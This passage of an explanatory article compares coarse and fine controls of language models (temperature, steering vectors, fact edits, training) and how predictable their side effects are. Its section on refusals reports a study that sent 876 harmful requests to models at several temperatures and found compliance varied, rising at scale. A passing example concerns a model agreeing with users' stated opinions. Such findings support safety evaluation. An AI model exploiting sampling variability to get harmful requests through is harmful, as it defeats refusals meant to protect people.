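# Coarse and fine control of language models, and how predictable each is

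## Where a language model can be adjusted

A language model is a computer program that continues a text one small piece at a time. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Developers can change a model's behaviour in several ways, some with much broader effects than others. The sampling temperature is a coarse control because this single number affects every word the model produces. A fine control is much narrower, such as an edit to the model's internal numbers meant to change one fact, like the club a footballer plays for.

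Both coarse and fine controls can have unintended effects, which developers want to know about before the public uses the model. A small edit should be easier to predict because it changes less, but a broad control has few settings, so a developer can try them all beforehand. To compare them, we need to know where in the model each control acts, so it helps to follow a piece of text through the model first.

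### From a text to its next token

The pieces are called tokens. A token is typically a word or part of a word, according to *Mathematics of LLMs 2026* (University of Edinburgh Business School, 2026). A list of every possible English word would be enormous, so models split a word like "unhappiness" into parts that also appear in other words. The list of tokens is still long. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026) reports 248,320 tokens for Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small model whose internals anyone can download. The sizes given below are for that model.

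Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Argonne National Laboratory's *LLM Introduction* (2026) illustrates this with "The cat sat on the", where "mat" gets 0.41, "floor" 0.19 and "sofa" 0.11, leaving 0.29 for all other tokens combined. The program draws one token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. An assistant's whole answer is produced by repeating these steps. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin's *Speech and Language Processing* (2026), the program draws "all" after "So long and thanks for", the model computes new probabilities with "all" included, and the program then draws "the".

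To turn text into probabilities, the model first looks up a vector, which is a list of numbers, for each token. *A Bias in Disguise* (Syed, 2026) reports that this vector has 1,024 entries in Qwen3.5-0.8B. The vector then goes through a stack of layers, 24 in this model, and each layer changes it. A token's hidden state at a given layer is the vector the model has computed for it at that layer.

The layers change the hidden state by adding to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, write the rule for one layer roughly like this (they leave out a rescaling step):

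hidden state after the layer = hidden state before it + what attention adds + what the MLP adds

After 24 layers, the hidden state is the starting vector plus 48 contributions. Later contributions add to earlier ones without replacing them. This matters for control because a vector that a developer adds at layer 10 stays in the sum, and layers 11 to 24 compute with it.

Attention carries information from one token to another. For each token the model computes a "query" vector, and for that token and every earlier one a "key" vector. The better a query and a key match, the more of the other token's information attention adds to the hidden state. In "Lionel Messi plays for the club", attention can in this way bring information from "Messi" to the last word, where the model needs it to continue the sentence. (Three in four of Qwen3.5-0.8B's layers use a cheaper variant called linear attention,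 but the job is the same.)

The multi-layer perceptron (MLP) processes each token separately. It multiplies the hidden state by one matrix to get a longer vector, applies a simple function to each entry (in the original design, negative numbers become zero), and multiplies by another matrix to return to the original length. According to Barez and colleagues, attention mostly routes and combines information across tokens, while MLPs often transform it and retrieve facts. People who want to change a fact therefore tend to edit the MLPs.

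A matrix is a rectangular grid of numbers. When the model multiplies a hidden state by a matrix, each number in the result is a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state, with the matrix's entries as the weights. The language part of Qwen3.5-0.8B has about 752 million weights. They stay the same for every text, while the model computes new hidden states for each text and discards them afterwards.

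At the end of the stack, the model turns the last token's hidden state into a score, called a logit, for each token on the list. A higher logit means a likelier token. A standard function, the softmax, then converts the logits into probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total. *From Directions to Cones* (2025) gives this conversion as the last step in its outline of the whole path. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. In the cat example, "mat" is about 2.2 times as likely as "floor" because its logit is 0.77 higher.

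The program then picks a token, either by drawing at random according to the probabilities or by always taking the most likely one. Random drawing is why the same question may get two different answers.

### Four places to intervene

A developer can intervene at four points on this path: the prompt, the weights, the hidden states and the draw. *AI Steerability 360* (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2026) describes an IBM software toolkit that sorts controls in the same way, by whether they change the model's input, the model itself, its computation while it runs, or its output.

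**The prompt** is the text the model has to continue. In an assistant, it contains a system prompt, where the developer sets the assistant's role and tone, followed by the user's question. Jurafsky and Martin give this sample system prompt: "You are a helpful and knowledgeable assistant. Answer concisely and correctly." They point out that prompting changes the context and the numbers the model computes from it, but not the weights. Deleting these instructions from the prompt therefore leaves no change in the model.

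**The hidden states** can be adjusted by anyone who runs the model on their own machines. The usual tool is a steering vector, a direction that the developer adds to the hidden states while the model generates text. One common way to make the vector is to collect pairs of texts in which one text shows a behaviour and the other does not, run the model on both, and average the differences between their hidden states. The developer then chooses the layer and the strength. Miehling and colleagues give the example of an older Llama model that tends to agree with whatever opinion the user has stated. They add the vector for this habit at layer 15 with a strength of −10, which is negative because they want to reduce the habit.

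A change to **the weights** affects every user and every prompt until someone restores the old values. The narrowest tool for making such a change is the fact edit. The developer names a subject and a new fact about it, and a method computes new values for part of a matrix, usually in an MLP, so that the model completes sentences about that subject differently. Another language model, rather than a formula, can also supply the new values, as Claude Opus 5.5 did in Kundu's experiments.

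**The draw** comes last on the path. The best-known setting is the temperature, a number by which the program divides all logits before it turns them into probabilities. Other settings exclude unlikely tokens. For one set of tests, Syed used a temperature of 0.6 and allowed only the 20 most likely tokens, among other settings. These settings don't change the computation that produced the logits, but the drawn token joins the text, and every later step depends on it.

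### Training

Training also changes the weights, but it needs a separate explanation because the developer does not choose their new values.

A model's 752 million weights are set by training, since there are too many to write by hand. During training, the model computes probabilities for the next token of a text whose continuation is known. The loss measures how far off the model was, and is usually the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct token. If the sentence about the cat continues with "mat", the model's probability of 0.41 gives a loss of 0.89, while a probability of 0.9 would have given a loss of 0.11.

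Training then calculates, for each weight, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and by how much. Together, these values form the gradient. Gradient descent moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats the procedure with more text. Teaching slides from LUMS (2026), a university in Lahore, contrast this with ordinary use, in which the model runs with its weights fixed.

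Developers first train a model on vast amounts of text, which is called pretraining. They then apply instruction tuning, which Jurafsky and Martin describe as further training on questions and commands paired with suitable responses. A developer who wants to change the finished model can train it further in the same way on a few hundred examples of the desired behaviour.

The other option is a reward. The model writes whole answers, a person or a program scores each one, and gradient descent makes high-scoring answers more probable. Often each answer gets several scores, such as one for correctness and one for brevity, and the developer sets how much each counts with a number called a reward weight. Despite its name, a reward weight is a setting of the training process and is unrelated to the weights in the model's matrices.

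When training with examples or a reward, the developer decides what the model should do better, and gradient descent finds weights that do it. Barez and colleagues make a similar point about neural networks in general, that people specify how a model learns but not what it learns. The developer can still limit which weights change. Syed, for example, wanted Qwen3.5-0.8B to finish its reasoning instead of looping. He summed the size of each weight's gradient over a sample of training text and trained only the weights with the largest sums, in one case just 140 of them.

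### Two example tasks

Suppose a developer's assistant answers in six paragraphs where one would do, and names the wrong club for Lionel Messi. The developer wants it to be more concise and to know that Messi now plays for Inter Miami. These two tasks will serve as examples throughout.

The second comes from research on fact editing. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) represents a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, here Lionel Messi, team, Inter Miami. The edit replaces an older object, Paris Saint-Germain. The task assumes a model whose training text ends before Messi's move in 2023, since the pretraining text of newer models will include the fact. The fact is still true. Messi's contract runs until 2028, according to The News International's *Lionel Messi retires from Argentina, but what about Inter Miami?*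 (2026), and he was in the team that lost to Columbus Crew in the 2026 playoffs (Saint Romain, *Inter Miami desperdició un año de Messi*, 2026).

At first sight the controls suit the two tasks as follows.

| Control | More concise answers | Messi plays for Inter Miami |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | An instruction to be brief | A sentence that names his club |
| Sampling settings | Temperature has no obvious bearing; a limit on tokens cuts answers off in mid-sentence | No use: temperature leaves the order of the candidates as it was |
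| Steering vector | A direction from long answers to short ones | A poor fit: the vector acts on every answer, also those about other players |
| Training | Short sample answers, or a reward for brevity | Texts that mention the new club |
| Fact edit | No single fact to rewrite | Made for this |

The prompt and training can serve for either task, but the rest of the table has a clear pattern. A broad control seems natural for concision, which is a trait of all the assistant's answers and which a developer couldn't expect to find in any one place in the weights. A narrow control seems natural for Messi's club because it is a single association.

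The table doesn't show side effects, though. Making an assistant more concise may also change it in ways the developer didn't want. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) mentions earlier work in which a model that became more concise also came across as less expert.

Messi's case is less simple, because some other facts should change along with his club. A player who moves from Paris to Miami also plays in another league and lives in another country, and Cohen and colleagues argue that an edited model should get these facts right as well. This edit should leave his date of birth and whatever the model has stored about his national team unchanged. Messi retired from Argentina's team in August 2026, so an old model is out of date on that too, but his retirement does not follow from his change of club and would need a separate edit.

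In both cases the developer can check the intended change in a minute by asking the assistant a few questions. Side effects are harder to check because they could appear anywhere in the model's behaviour. For which of these controls can the developer predict them?

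## What coarse and fine mean, and when a consequence is foreseeable

A control can be coarse in one respect and fine in another. A fact edit, for example, can change more than a million numbers in a model, although the developer only wants to change which club the model names for one footballer. Before asking whether coarse or fine controls are more predictable, we need to say which respect we mean.

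### Three senses of grain

The grain of an intervention is how coarse or fine it is, and can refer to its handle, its target or its footprint. The handle is how many numbers the developer can set. The target is what the developer wants to change, from one fact to a general trait. The footprint is every change the intervention makes to the model's behaviour, intended or not.

The handle for temperature is a single number. The handle for a fact edit can be counted as the one fact the developer types in, or as the entries in the MLP matrix that the edit changes, of which Qwen3.5-0.8B has more than a million. The larger count is more useful here, because each fact changes the matrix differently and nobody could try them all beforehand. A steering vector falls between temperature and a fact edit. It has 1,024 entries in that model, but once a developer has made a vector for concision, only the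 layer and the strength are left to choose.

Targets also range from broad to narrow. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, sort them into three levels. For example, a broad target is that the model expresses autonomy, a narrower one is that it does so by presenting decisions as self-made, and the narrowest is that it uses the word "self-authored". They scored answers from 0 to 4, counting fluency and how well the answer followed the user's instruction as well as whether it met the target. On Google's Gemma-2-9B, steering vectors made by averaging differences scored 2.76 for the broadest targets but 0.07 for the narrowest, about the same as no steering. Instructions in the prompt scored around 3 at every level. So a steering vector can suit a broad target and be useless for a narrow one, while prompts worked for both.

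We can't tell how many other behaviours an intervention will change just from what we adjust or which behaviour we target. Ong and colleagues measured how steering one behaviour affects 66 others. In the small model Gemma-3-4B, steering towards more initiative changed 36 of them, while steering the detection of harmful intent changed only 9. Both interventions applied a single vector to the same layer, with only its strength to adjust.

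A wide footprint can also be simple. Temperature changes the probabilities at every step, but always by the same rule. In the sentence about the cat, "mat" was 2.2 times as likely as "floor". At a temperature of 2 it is about 1.5 times as likely, which anyone can calculate from the original probabilities. A developer could get the same result by halving every number in the matrix that turns the last hidden state into logits. This assumes the model doesn't also use that matrix to look up token vectors, as some small models do. With 248,320 tokens and 1,024 numbers for each, the edit would change about 254 million weights but have exactly the same footprint as a single temperature setting.

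### Four questions about a consequence

A developer who wants to foresee the consequences of an intervention has four questions to answer:

1. Will the intended change occur?
2. Will its implications follow?
3. What else will move?
4. Do the answers hold for new inputs?

In Messi's case, the intended change is that the assistant names Inter Miami as his club, however the user phrases the question. This implies that he also plays in a new league and country. Concision has hardly any implications of this kind. Shorter answers use fewer tokens, but it doesn't follow that they should sound less expert.

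Researchers call such implications ripple effects, but they use the term in two ways. Cohen and colleagues, who introduced the term, define the ripple effect of an edit as the set of facts that the model must add, change or delete to fit the new fact. They call the number of these facts the edit's severity. Moving Rome from Italy to France would be severe, since the Colosseum would then be in France too and the Romans would presumably speak French. The effects of giving the musician Prince another sibling would be more local.

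Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *RippleBench*, use "ripple effect" for any unintended change in related knowledge. For example, a developer removes a model's knowledge of virology and the model gets worse at questions about allergies. This isn't a ripple effect by the older definition, because nothing about allergies follows from the removal. *ChainEdit* (2025) uses the term both for changes that follow from an edit and for unintended ones, but distinguishes "beneficial" from "harmful" ripple effects. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) scores the facts that should change separately from those that should stay the same.

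Here "ripple effect" keeps its older meaning, a change in other facts that logically follows from an edited fact and so should happen. A side effect is a change that was neither intended nor implied, like the lost knowledge of allergies. The distinction matters because a small footprint isn't always good. If the edited model gives Messi's team as Inter Miami but still gives his league as the French one, the edit's footprint is small because a ripple effect is missing.

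What else will change is the hardest question to answer, because the answer depends on where one looks. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) compares a model before and after a set of fact edits. A standard benchmark of yes-or-no questions showed almost no difference. An automated search through longer answers found that the edited model often ignored the prompt and drifted into the politics of Belarus, Albania or the USSR. It also tended to present entertainers as political figures. The drift matched the content of the edits, so it makes some sense in hindsight, but a developer who relied on the benchmark would have missed it.

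Users will ask things that no developer has tried. Developers may also want to reuse an intervention on another model, but Barez and colleagues caution that an intervention that works on one model may not transfer to another model or setting. They add that even confirming that a mechanism causes a behaviour does not guarantee reliable control. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of methods that use findings about mechanisms, similarly reports that edits and steering based on these findings often lack robustness and predictability.

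### Forecasts and tests

A forecast is a prediction that the developer makes before applying the intervention and scores afterwards. Suppose the developer instead edits a copy of the model, asks it 10,000 questions and deletes the copy if the answers are bad. This is a sensible precaution, but it is a test rather than a forecast, because the developer learns what the edit does by making it. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) similarly distinguishes "anticipative" predictors, which work before a system runs, from "reactive" ones, which use its output.

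Forecasting the effects of steering can take much less computation than testing them. Ong and colleagues generated about 128,000 steered answers per model to test their steering vectors, but their forecasts needed at most 2,039 unsteered answers per model.

A developer can also use a test to make a forecast. If a temperature of 0.7 gave good answers to 10,000 questions last week, the developer may predict that it will do the same for next week's users. That prediction can be wrong even if the test was flawless.

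How foreseeable a consequence is also depends on who is predicting it and what methods and resources they have. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* therefore defines predictability relative to a set of prediction methods and a budget. A side effect that looks random today may be easy to forecast with a better method, so a failed forecast doesn't prove that nobody could have predicted the side effect.

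The simplest way to score a forecast is to check whether the behaviour became stronger or weaker, as predicted. Guessing can do fairly well at this, so the score needs a baseline. For the side effects it predicted to be largest, Ong and colleagues' method got 68–78% of the directions right, depending on the model, compared with 50–58% for always guessing the more common direction.

A forecast can also rank behaviours by how much they will change. The usual score is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the predicted order is right, around 0 if it is unrelated to the true order, and −1 if it is reversed. A developer can use a ranking to decide which side effects to test for first, but not whether to release the model, because even the largest change on the list might be trivial. For that, the developer needs a forecast of size, such as a fall of 0.2 points in expertise on a four-point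 scale, scored by how far it was from the actual change. Ong and colleagues' method gives directions and rankings but no reliable sizes.

Probability forecasts should be calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the side effects predicted with 70% probability should occur. They are commonly scored with the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, but a score of zero may be impossible. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a biased coin that lands heads 70% of the time. The best possible forecast is a 0.7 probability of heads on every toss, which has an average score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. Always forecasting 0.5 would score 0.25, which isn't much worse. A language model that draws its tokens at random is somewhat like this coin, because even a perfect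 forecaster couldn't tell which answer it will give.

### The precision argument

According to the precision argument, finer interventions are more predictable because they change less. Versions of this argument are common in interpretability, the study of how neural networks work inside. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) suggests that understanding a network's parts better would allow "more surgical" edits with few side effects. *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2024) describes a simple formula, fitted to 50,000 steering vectors and their measured effects, that estimates what a new vector will do. The aim is to design vectors that make "precise and predictable changes".

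In steps, the argument is:

1. A fine handle allows a small change.
2. A small change has a small footprint.
3. A small footprint is easy to foresee.

A developer who can set each weight separately can make a small change to the weights, but a small change may not be enough to change a particular fact or ability. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* says that knowledge and abilities may belong to large, overlapping mechanisms, which would make them hard to isolate. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) notes that single neurons and weights often have no clear function of their own, so researchers increasingly look for coarser units. The first premise would be doubtful if even the best editing methods had to alter a large part of the network to change one fact.

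The clearest evidence against the second would be an edit to a few weights that spoils answers on unrelated subjects. Repeated edits might be a problem even if each one is harmless. *KLOD* (2026), a paper on an editing method, describes how an edit can slightly shift the probabilities of tokens it wasn't meant to affect, and warns that these shifts may add up. A developer who updates every footballer's club after each transfer window might notice the effect, though they may never notice it after correcting just one.

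The last premise, that interventions with smaller footprints are easier to predict, may not always hold. Fewer changes leave fewer things to predict, but a forecaster has to say which things will change, and one odd side effect among thousands of possible ones may be harder to name than a general shift in tone. Evidence that forecasts were no better for interventions with small footprints than for those with large ones would refute the premise. A large footprint doesn't always make an intervention unpredictable, since temperature has a very large one and part of its effect can be calculated.

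### The measurement argument

The measurement argument favours coarse controls, on the grounds that a developer can measure their few settings in advance:

1. A coarse control has few settings.
2. A developer can measure what each setting does.
3. The measurements carry over to new inputs and models.

"Coarse" here means that a control has few settings, whereas the precision argument is mainly about how much the control changes. Both arguments can therefore favour a control that has few settings and changes little.

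Earlier writers came close to this argument, though they mostly discussed describing complex systems rather than adjusting them. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) compares AI research with meteorology, where nobody tracks every molecule to predict the weather. It argues that studying a complex system at a higher level is often enough to predict what the system will do. Hoel (2016) makes a mathematical version of the argument in *When the map is better than the territory*, which argues that a large-scale description of a system can carry more information about causes than a fully detailed one. *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation* (2022) finds this with more than a dozen measures of causation when a system's next state is very uncertain. The detailed description does better in systems that are deterministic and reversible.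 A language model computes its logits deterministically but then samples each token at random, so it's not obvious which result applies.

The essay *The limited upside of interpretability* argues that coarse models of a complex system can make robust but limited predictions. A model of elections might predict that turnout will rise in a national crisis, but not the size of the rise. A reader objected that detailed knowledge can support coarse predictions too. Someone who roughly knows how the game-playing program AlphaZero works can't predict its moves but can predict that it will win. If that is right, a developer who studies the weights closely might still make only broad forecasts, but those forecasts would be useful.

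Whether coarse control involves few settings depends on how many controls the developer combines. Testing every value of a single reward weight with ten possible values takes ten training runs. Five such weights have 100,000 combinations, and nobody will train that many models. The first premise would fail if the effects of one setting depended so strongly on the others that measuring them one at a time was useless.

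Measuring even a single setting takes some work, because the developer must decide which questions to ask and which behaviours to look for. For each model, Ong and colleagues scored 128,000 answers on 67 behaviours, producing more than eight million scores. Side effects that matter to users but repeatedly go undetected in tests of this size would be evidence against the second premise.

The evidence on whether measurements carry over to other models is mixed. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, 2026) studied steering vectors that each represent one small feature of a model's hidden states. It measured 300 of them in each of four models and looked for properties that could have predicted their side effects. The predictions beat simple baselines in all four models, but the best predictor varied. In GPT-2-small, the features that disturbed the most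 others tended to have many similar features nearby. In Llama-3.1-8B, the size of a feature's direct effect on the logits was a better predictor. A rule learned on one of these models could therefore mislead a developer who applied it to the other.

Rinberg and colleagues found more agreement between models. They tested eight methods of removing knowledge from a model and plotted the loss of accuracy against how closely each question was related to the removed topic. The curves were nearly identical across four families of models, which suggests that the damage depends more on the method than on the model. This doesn't contradict Duan's result, because Rinberg's methods change the weights and Duan's vectors don't. Neither study tested a control as coarse as temperature, for which the premise is most likely to be true.

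## Temperature and other sampling settings

Temperature is a single number, and the program applies it by a fixed formula that gives its exact effect on the next token. The formula is much less help in predicting temperature's effect on a whole answer, which may be a thousand tokens long, so researchers have had to measure how it affects accuracy, repetition, variety and refusals.

### One token

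If the model gives token i the logit z_i, the token's probability at temperature T is

p_i = exp(z_i/T) / Σ_j exp(z_j/T)

where exp(x) means e to the power of x and the sum runs over every token in the vocabulary. Suppose an old model is naming the city where Messi plays and has only three candidates: "Paris" with a logit of 2, "Miami" with 1 and "Barcelona" with 0. At T = 1 the three exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so "Paris" gets 7.39/11.11, or about 0.67. At T = 0.5 the logits double to 4, 2 and 0, and at T = 2 they halve.

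| T | Paris | Miami | Barcelona | Left by top-p of 0.85 | Left by min-p of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 | Paris | Paris |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 | Paris, Miami | Paris, Miami |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 | all three | all three |

Changing the temperature never changes the order of the tokens by probability. The ratio between two tokens' probabilities is exp((z_i − z_j)/T), which is above 1 at any temperature if z_i is the larger logit. In this example, raising the temperature makes the model output "Miami" more often, but never more than a third of the time, and "Paris" always remains more likely.

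The spread always grows with T, unless all the logits are equal. The usual measure of spread is entropy, −Σ p_i ln p_i, which here rises from 0.44 to 0.83 to 1.02. Its maximum for three tokens is 1.10, when all are equally likely. The slope of entropy against T is the variance of the logits (weighted by the current probabilities) divided by T³, which can't be negative. At T = 0 the formula for the probabilities would divide by zero, so programs take the top token instead, a method called greedy decoding.

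Top-p and min-p remove unlikely tokens before the draw. Google's *Content generation parameters* describes top-p as selecting tokens from most to least probable until their probabilities add up to the chosen value. With a top-p of 0.85 at T = 1, "Paris" and "Miami" together reach 0.91, so top-p removes "Barcelona" and the probabilities of the other two rise to 0.73 and 0.27. Min-p keeps tokens whose probability is at least a set fraction of the top token's. A min-p of 0.2 sets the cutoff at a fifth of the top token's probability, or 0.13 at T = 1.

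The table is for a program that applies the temperature before it removes tokens. A program that removes tokens first would keep "Paris" and "Miami" at every temperature, so the same two settings can give different results in different software.

### A thousand tokens

If each token has a 0.1% chance of being an error and the draws are independent, the chance of at least one error in a 1,000-token answer is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%.

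Small changes in temperature can greatly change how many answers contain an error. Suppose each step of a 1,000-token answer has one right token and one wrong one, and the wrong one has a probability of 0.1% at T = 1. At T = 0.7, that probability falls to about 0.005%, and about 5% of answers contain an error. At T = 1.5, it rises to about 1%, and nearly all answers contain one.

Real draws aren't independent, since each one affects those after it. A wrong number in the third line of a calculation may make the later lines wrong too, or the model may identify the mistake and start again. The wrong token may also be the most probable one, in which case a lower temperature makes the error more likely. So a developer can't use the formula to predict whether a lower temperature will give better answers.

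### Accuracy and repetition

Reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer, can get stuck repeating themselves at low temperatures. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, gave open models problems from the AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest, and drew 20 answers per problem at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1. They counted an answer as looping if the same sequence of 30 units of text appeared at least 20 times. All the reasoning models looped at low temperatures, and looping decreased as the temperature rose. At low temperature, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights looped in 76% of its answers, and a version with 32 billion looped in 37%.

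Pipis and colleagues trace much of this to steps that a model finds hard to learn. Suppose that in the training text the right next step comes 70% of the time and a repeat of an earlier remark comes 30% of the time, but the model can't distinguish the right step from nine wrong ones. It will give each of the ten steps a probability of 7% and the repeat 30%. Greedy decoding then repeats the remark every time. At T = 0.5 the model repeats it 65% of the time, and at T = 1 only 30%, but nine out of ten of its other steps are wrong. Small models trained to imitate a larger one stopped looping at higher temperatures but still wrote longer answers than the larger model. Pipis and colleagues therefore call temperature "a stopgap".

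Whether a higher temperature also improves accuracy depends on the model. *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026) tested versions of Qwen3 compressed to two bits per weight. Going from greedy decoding to T = 0.6 raised the 32-billion-weight model's accuracy from 60.6% to 65.0% and shortened its answers by more than a quarter. The 8-billion-weight model's accuracy stayed at 16–17%, and almost all its answers looped or ran out of space at both settings. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) made the same change with Llama 3.1 8B on mathematics problems. Accuracy fell from 66.7% to 60.0% and the answers grew longer, but the test had only 60 problems, so the drop amounts to about four of them.

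Small samples are a common weakness in this research. *Temperature-Dependent Performance of Prompting Strategies in Extended Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) reports that accuracy peaks at 32.1% at moderate temperatures, compared with 31.4% at T = 0 and 29.5% at T = 1. With 156 trials per temperature, that is 50, 49 and 46 correct answers, and chance alone could easily produce these differences.

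In *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling*, Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe (2025) drew far more answers, 1,024 per question at each of twelve temperatures from 0.1 to 1.2. The average accuracy of Qwen3-4B hardly changed with temperature on any of five benchmarks, but some hard questions seemed solvable only at certain temperatures. When a question counted as solved if any answer was right, four Qwen3 models solved 7.3 percentage points more with all temperatures combined than at 0.6 alone.

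The combined runs had about twelve times as many attempts, but when Wu and colleagues gave one model 13,312 attempts per question at a single temperature, it solved no additional questions except by guessing. Their evidence about individual questions is weaker. One question had two correct answers out of 1,024 at T = 0.7 and none at 0.9, but even if the success rate were the same at both temperatures, about one in seven runs of 1,024 attempts would have no correct answers.

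### Variety and refusals

A higher temperature always spreads out the probabilities for the next token, but it doesn't always make a model's answers more varied. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026) had six models answer surveys in place of people. On the World Values Survey, a score for the spread of the answers rose from 0.81 at T = 0.1 to 1.09 at T = 1.5 for Qwen3.5-9B, but it moved by no more than 0.025 for three of the models. Those three may put nearly all their probability on one answer, which would leave temperature little to spread. The average answer may not move much either. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values, found no significant difference between temperature 0 and the vendors' recommended settings in any of eleven models.

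Min-p was meant to let developers get more varied text without it becoming nonsensical. *Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen et al., 2024) reported that people rated min-p's output above top-p's for both quality and diversity. *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch, 2025) reanalysed the ratings and found that the original analysis had left out a third of them, those for plain temperature sampling. Min-p was significantly better in only one of 12 comparisons after correction for the number of comparisons.

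Schaeffer and colleagues also ran nine models on school mathematics problems with 31 temperatures and several values of each cut-off, for a total of 589 combinations per model. Min-p had no consistent advantage when every method was tested at the same number of settings. In one of the original comparisons, min-p was tested at about ten times as many settings as plain sampling, and the best of many settings tends to look good by luck.

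For safety, consistency matters as well as the average. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful requests to four models, five times at each of four temperatures. Another language model labelled each answer as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. The table shows how many requests got more than one label in five tries at the same temperature.

| T | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 3 8B |
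|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 9.2% | 12.0% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 15.4% | 17.6% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 20.1% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 22.8% | 18.4% |

The labels varied even at T = 0, which Larsen attributes to rounding differences in the graphics chips and to inconsistent labelling. Full compliance was rarest at T = 1, at 3.0%, perhaps because more answers were incoherent. A developer who looked only at average compliance would have picked the temperature at which most models were least consistent.

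Five tries are also few compared with real use. If a model complies with a request 1% of the time, there is only a 5% chance that it will comply in five tries, but it will almost certainly comply at least once if a thousand users make the same request.

### Do the measurements carry over?

The measurement argument depends on results from one set of questions holding for others. Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026), in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, provide the best evidence that results can carry over in this way. They tested four models on code, mathematics and questions about what people in a story believe, typically drawing 1,500 answers per question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures. For nearly every question, the success rate peaked at a single temperature, either T = 0 or higher, and fell as the temperature moved away from it. A developer can find roughly where such a peak lies with a few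 well-spaced measurements.

Orly and colleagues let a model make K attempts at each question and counted a success if any attempt was right. The best temperature differed from question to question, and the best possible mixture of temperatures beat any fixed temperature by about 10% for some values of K. Most of that advantage disappeared when they chose a single temperature for each value of K.

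They then chose temperatures using question sets distorted to include too many hard or easy questions, and tested those temperatures on the original mix. The loss was under 10% for 99% of the moderately distorted sets and about 90% of the severely distorted ones, because very easy and very hard questions hardly affect the choice. With ten attempts, a model that is right half the time on a question will solve it 99.9% of the time, and one that is right once in 10,000 attempts will almost always fail. Temperature makes much difference only for questions in between, such as those with a 10% success rate.

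This is good evidence for carry-over to a different mix of questions, but each distortion stayed within one benchmark and one model. The effect of temperature can even change direction between models. *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (2026) tested six models on the same engineering tasks at temperatures from 0 to 1. Raising the temperature barely affected two Gemma 4 models and worsened the others' results without reasoning, but it improved gpt-oss-20b's results with more reasoning switched on.

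A developer may still be able to guess a new model's best temperature from how closely the model was tuned to the task. *Optimizing Temperature for Language Models with Multi-Sample Inference* (Du, Yang and Welleck, 2025) found that models closely tuned to a task did best at higher temperatures. The correlation between a model's distance from the task and its best temperature was −0.90 for mathematics and −0.78 for programming.

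So the measurement argument holds for temperature if the developer measures on the model that users will have and the kind of task they will bring. Some patterns recur across models. For example, higher temperatures tend to reduce looping and make refusals less consistent. But the best setting and the size of the effect don't carry over reliably, so a developer who changes models should measure again.

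### Providers withdraw the settings

Developers can no longer choose a temperature for many of the leading commercial models. Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* strongly recommended the default temperature of 1.0 because the model's reasoning was optimised for it, and warned that lower values might cause looping or worse performance. From Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite onwards, Google's service ignores temperature, top-p and top-k (a fixed limit on the number of candidate tokens), and future generations are set to reject requests that include them. TechDevNotes (2026), which tracks Google's documentation, dates this change to July 21, 2026.

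Anthropic's service returns an error if a request to Claude Opus 4.7 or a later Opus model sets any of the three to a non-default value. Its *migration guide* doesn't explain the decision, but it recommends prompting instead and points out that a temperature of 0 never guaranteed identical outputs. OpenAI restricted temperature earlier. A developer's post on its forum, *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, reproduces an error message saying that only the default value of 1 is supported, and Microsoft lists temperature and top-p as unsupported with OpenAI's reasoning models. People who run open models on their own machines can still set any temperature.

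Many of these models instead offer a coarse setting for how much the model reasons before it answers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists five levels, from low to max. This setting has fewer values than temperature, but its effects don't carry over reliably from one model to the next either. Anthropic advises developers who move to Claude Opus 5 to test the levels again rather than keep one they tuned for an earlier model. It also warns that a lower level reduces the reasoning but doesn't reliably shorten the visible answer, so developers who want more concise answers have to ask for them in the prompt.

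## Reward weights and narrow training data

A developer can train a model to give concise answers, instead of asking for them in every prompt, by rewarding brevity or by training on short sample answers. The weight on the reward is a single number, like temperature. Sample answers give much finer control because the developer can choose every word. Both methods can also change behaviour unrelated to length.

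### What a reward does to the answers

Developers usually combine the reward with a penalty for moving away from the original model, because training on a score alone can produce nonsense that happens to score well. Training then tries to maximise

average reward − β × KL

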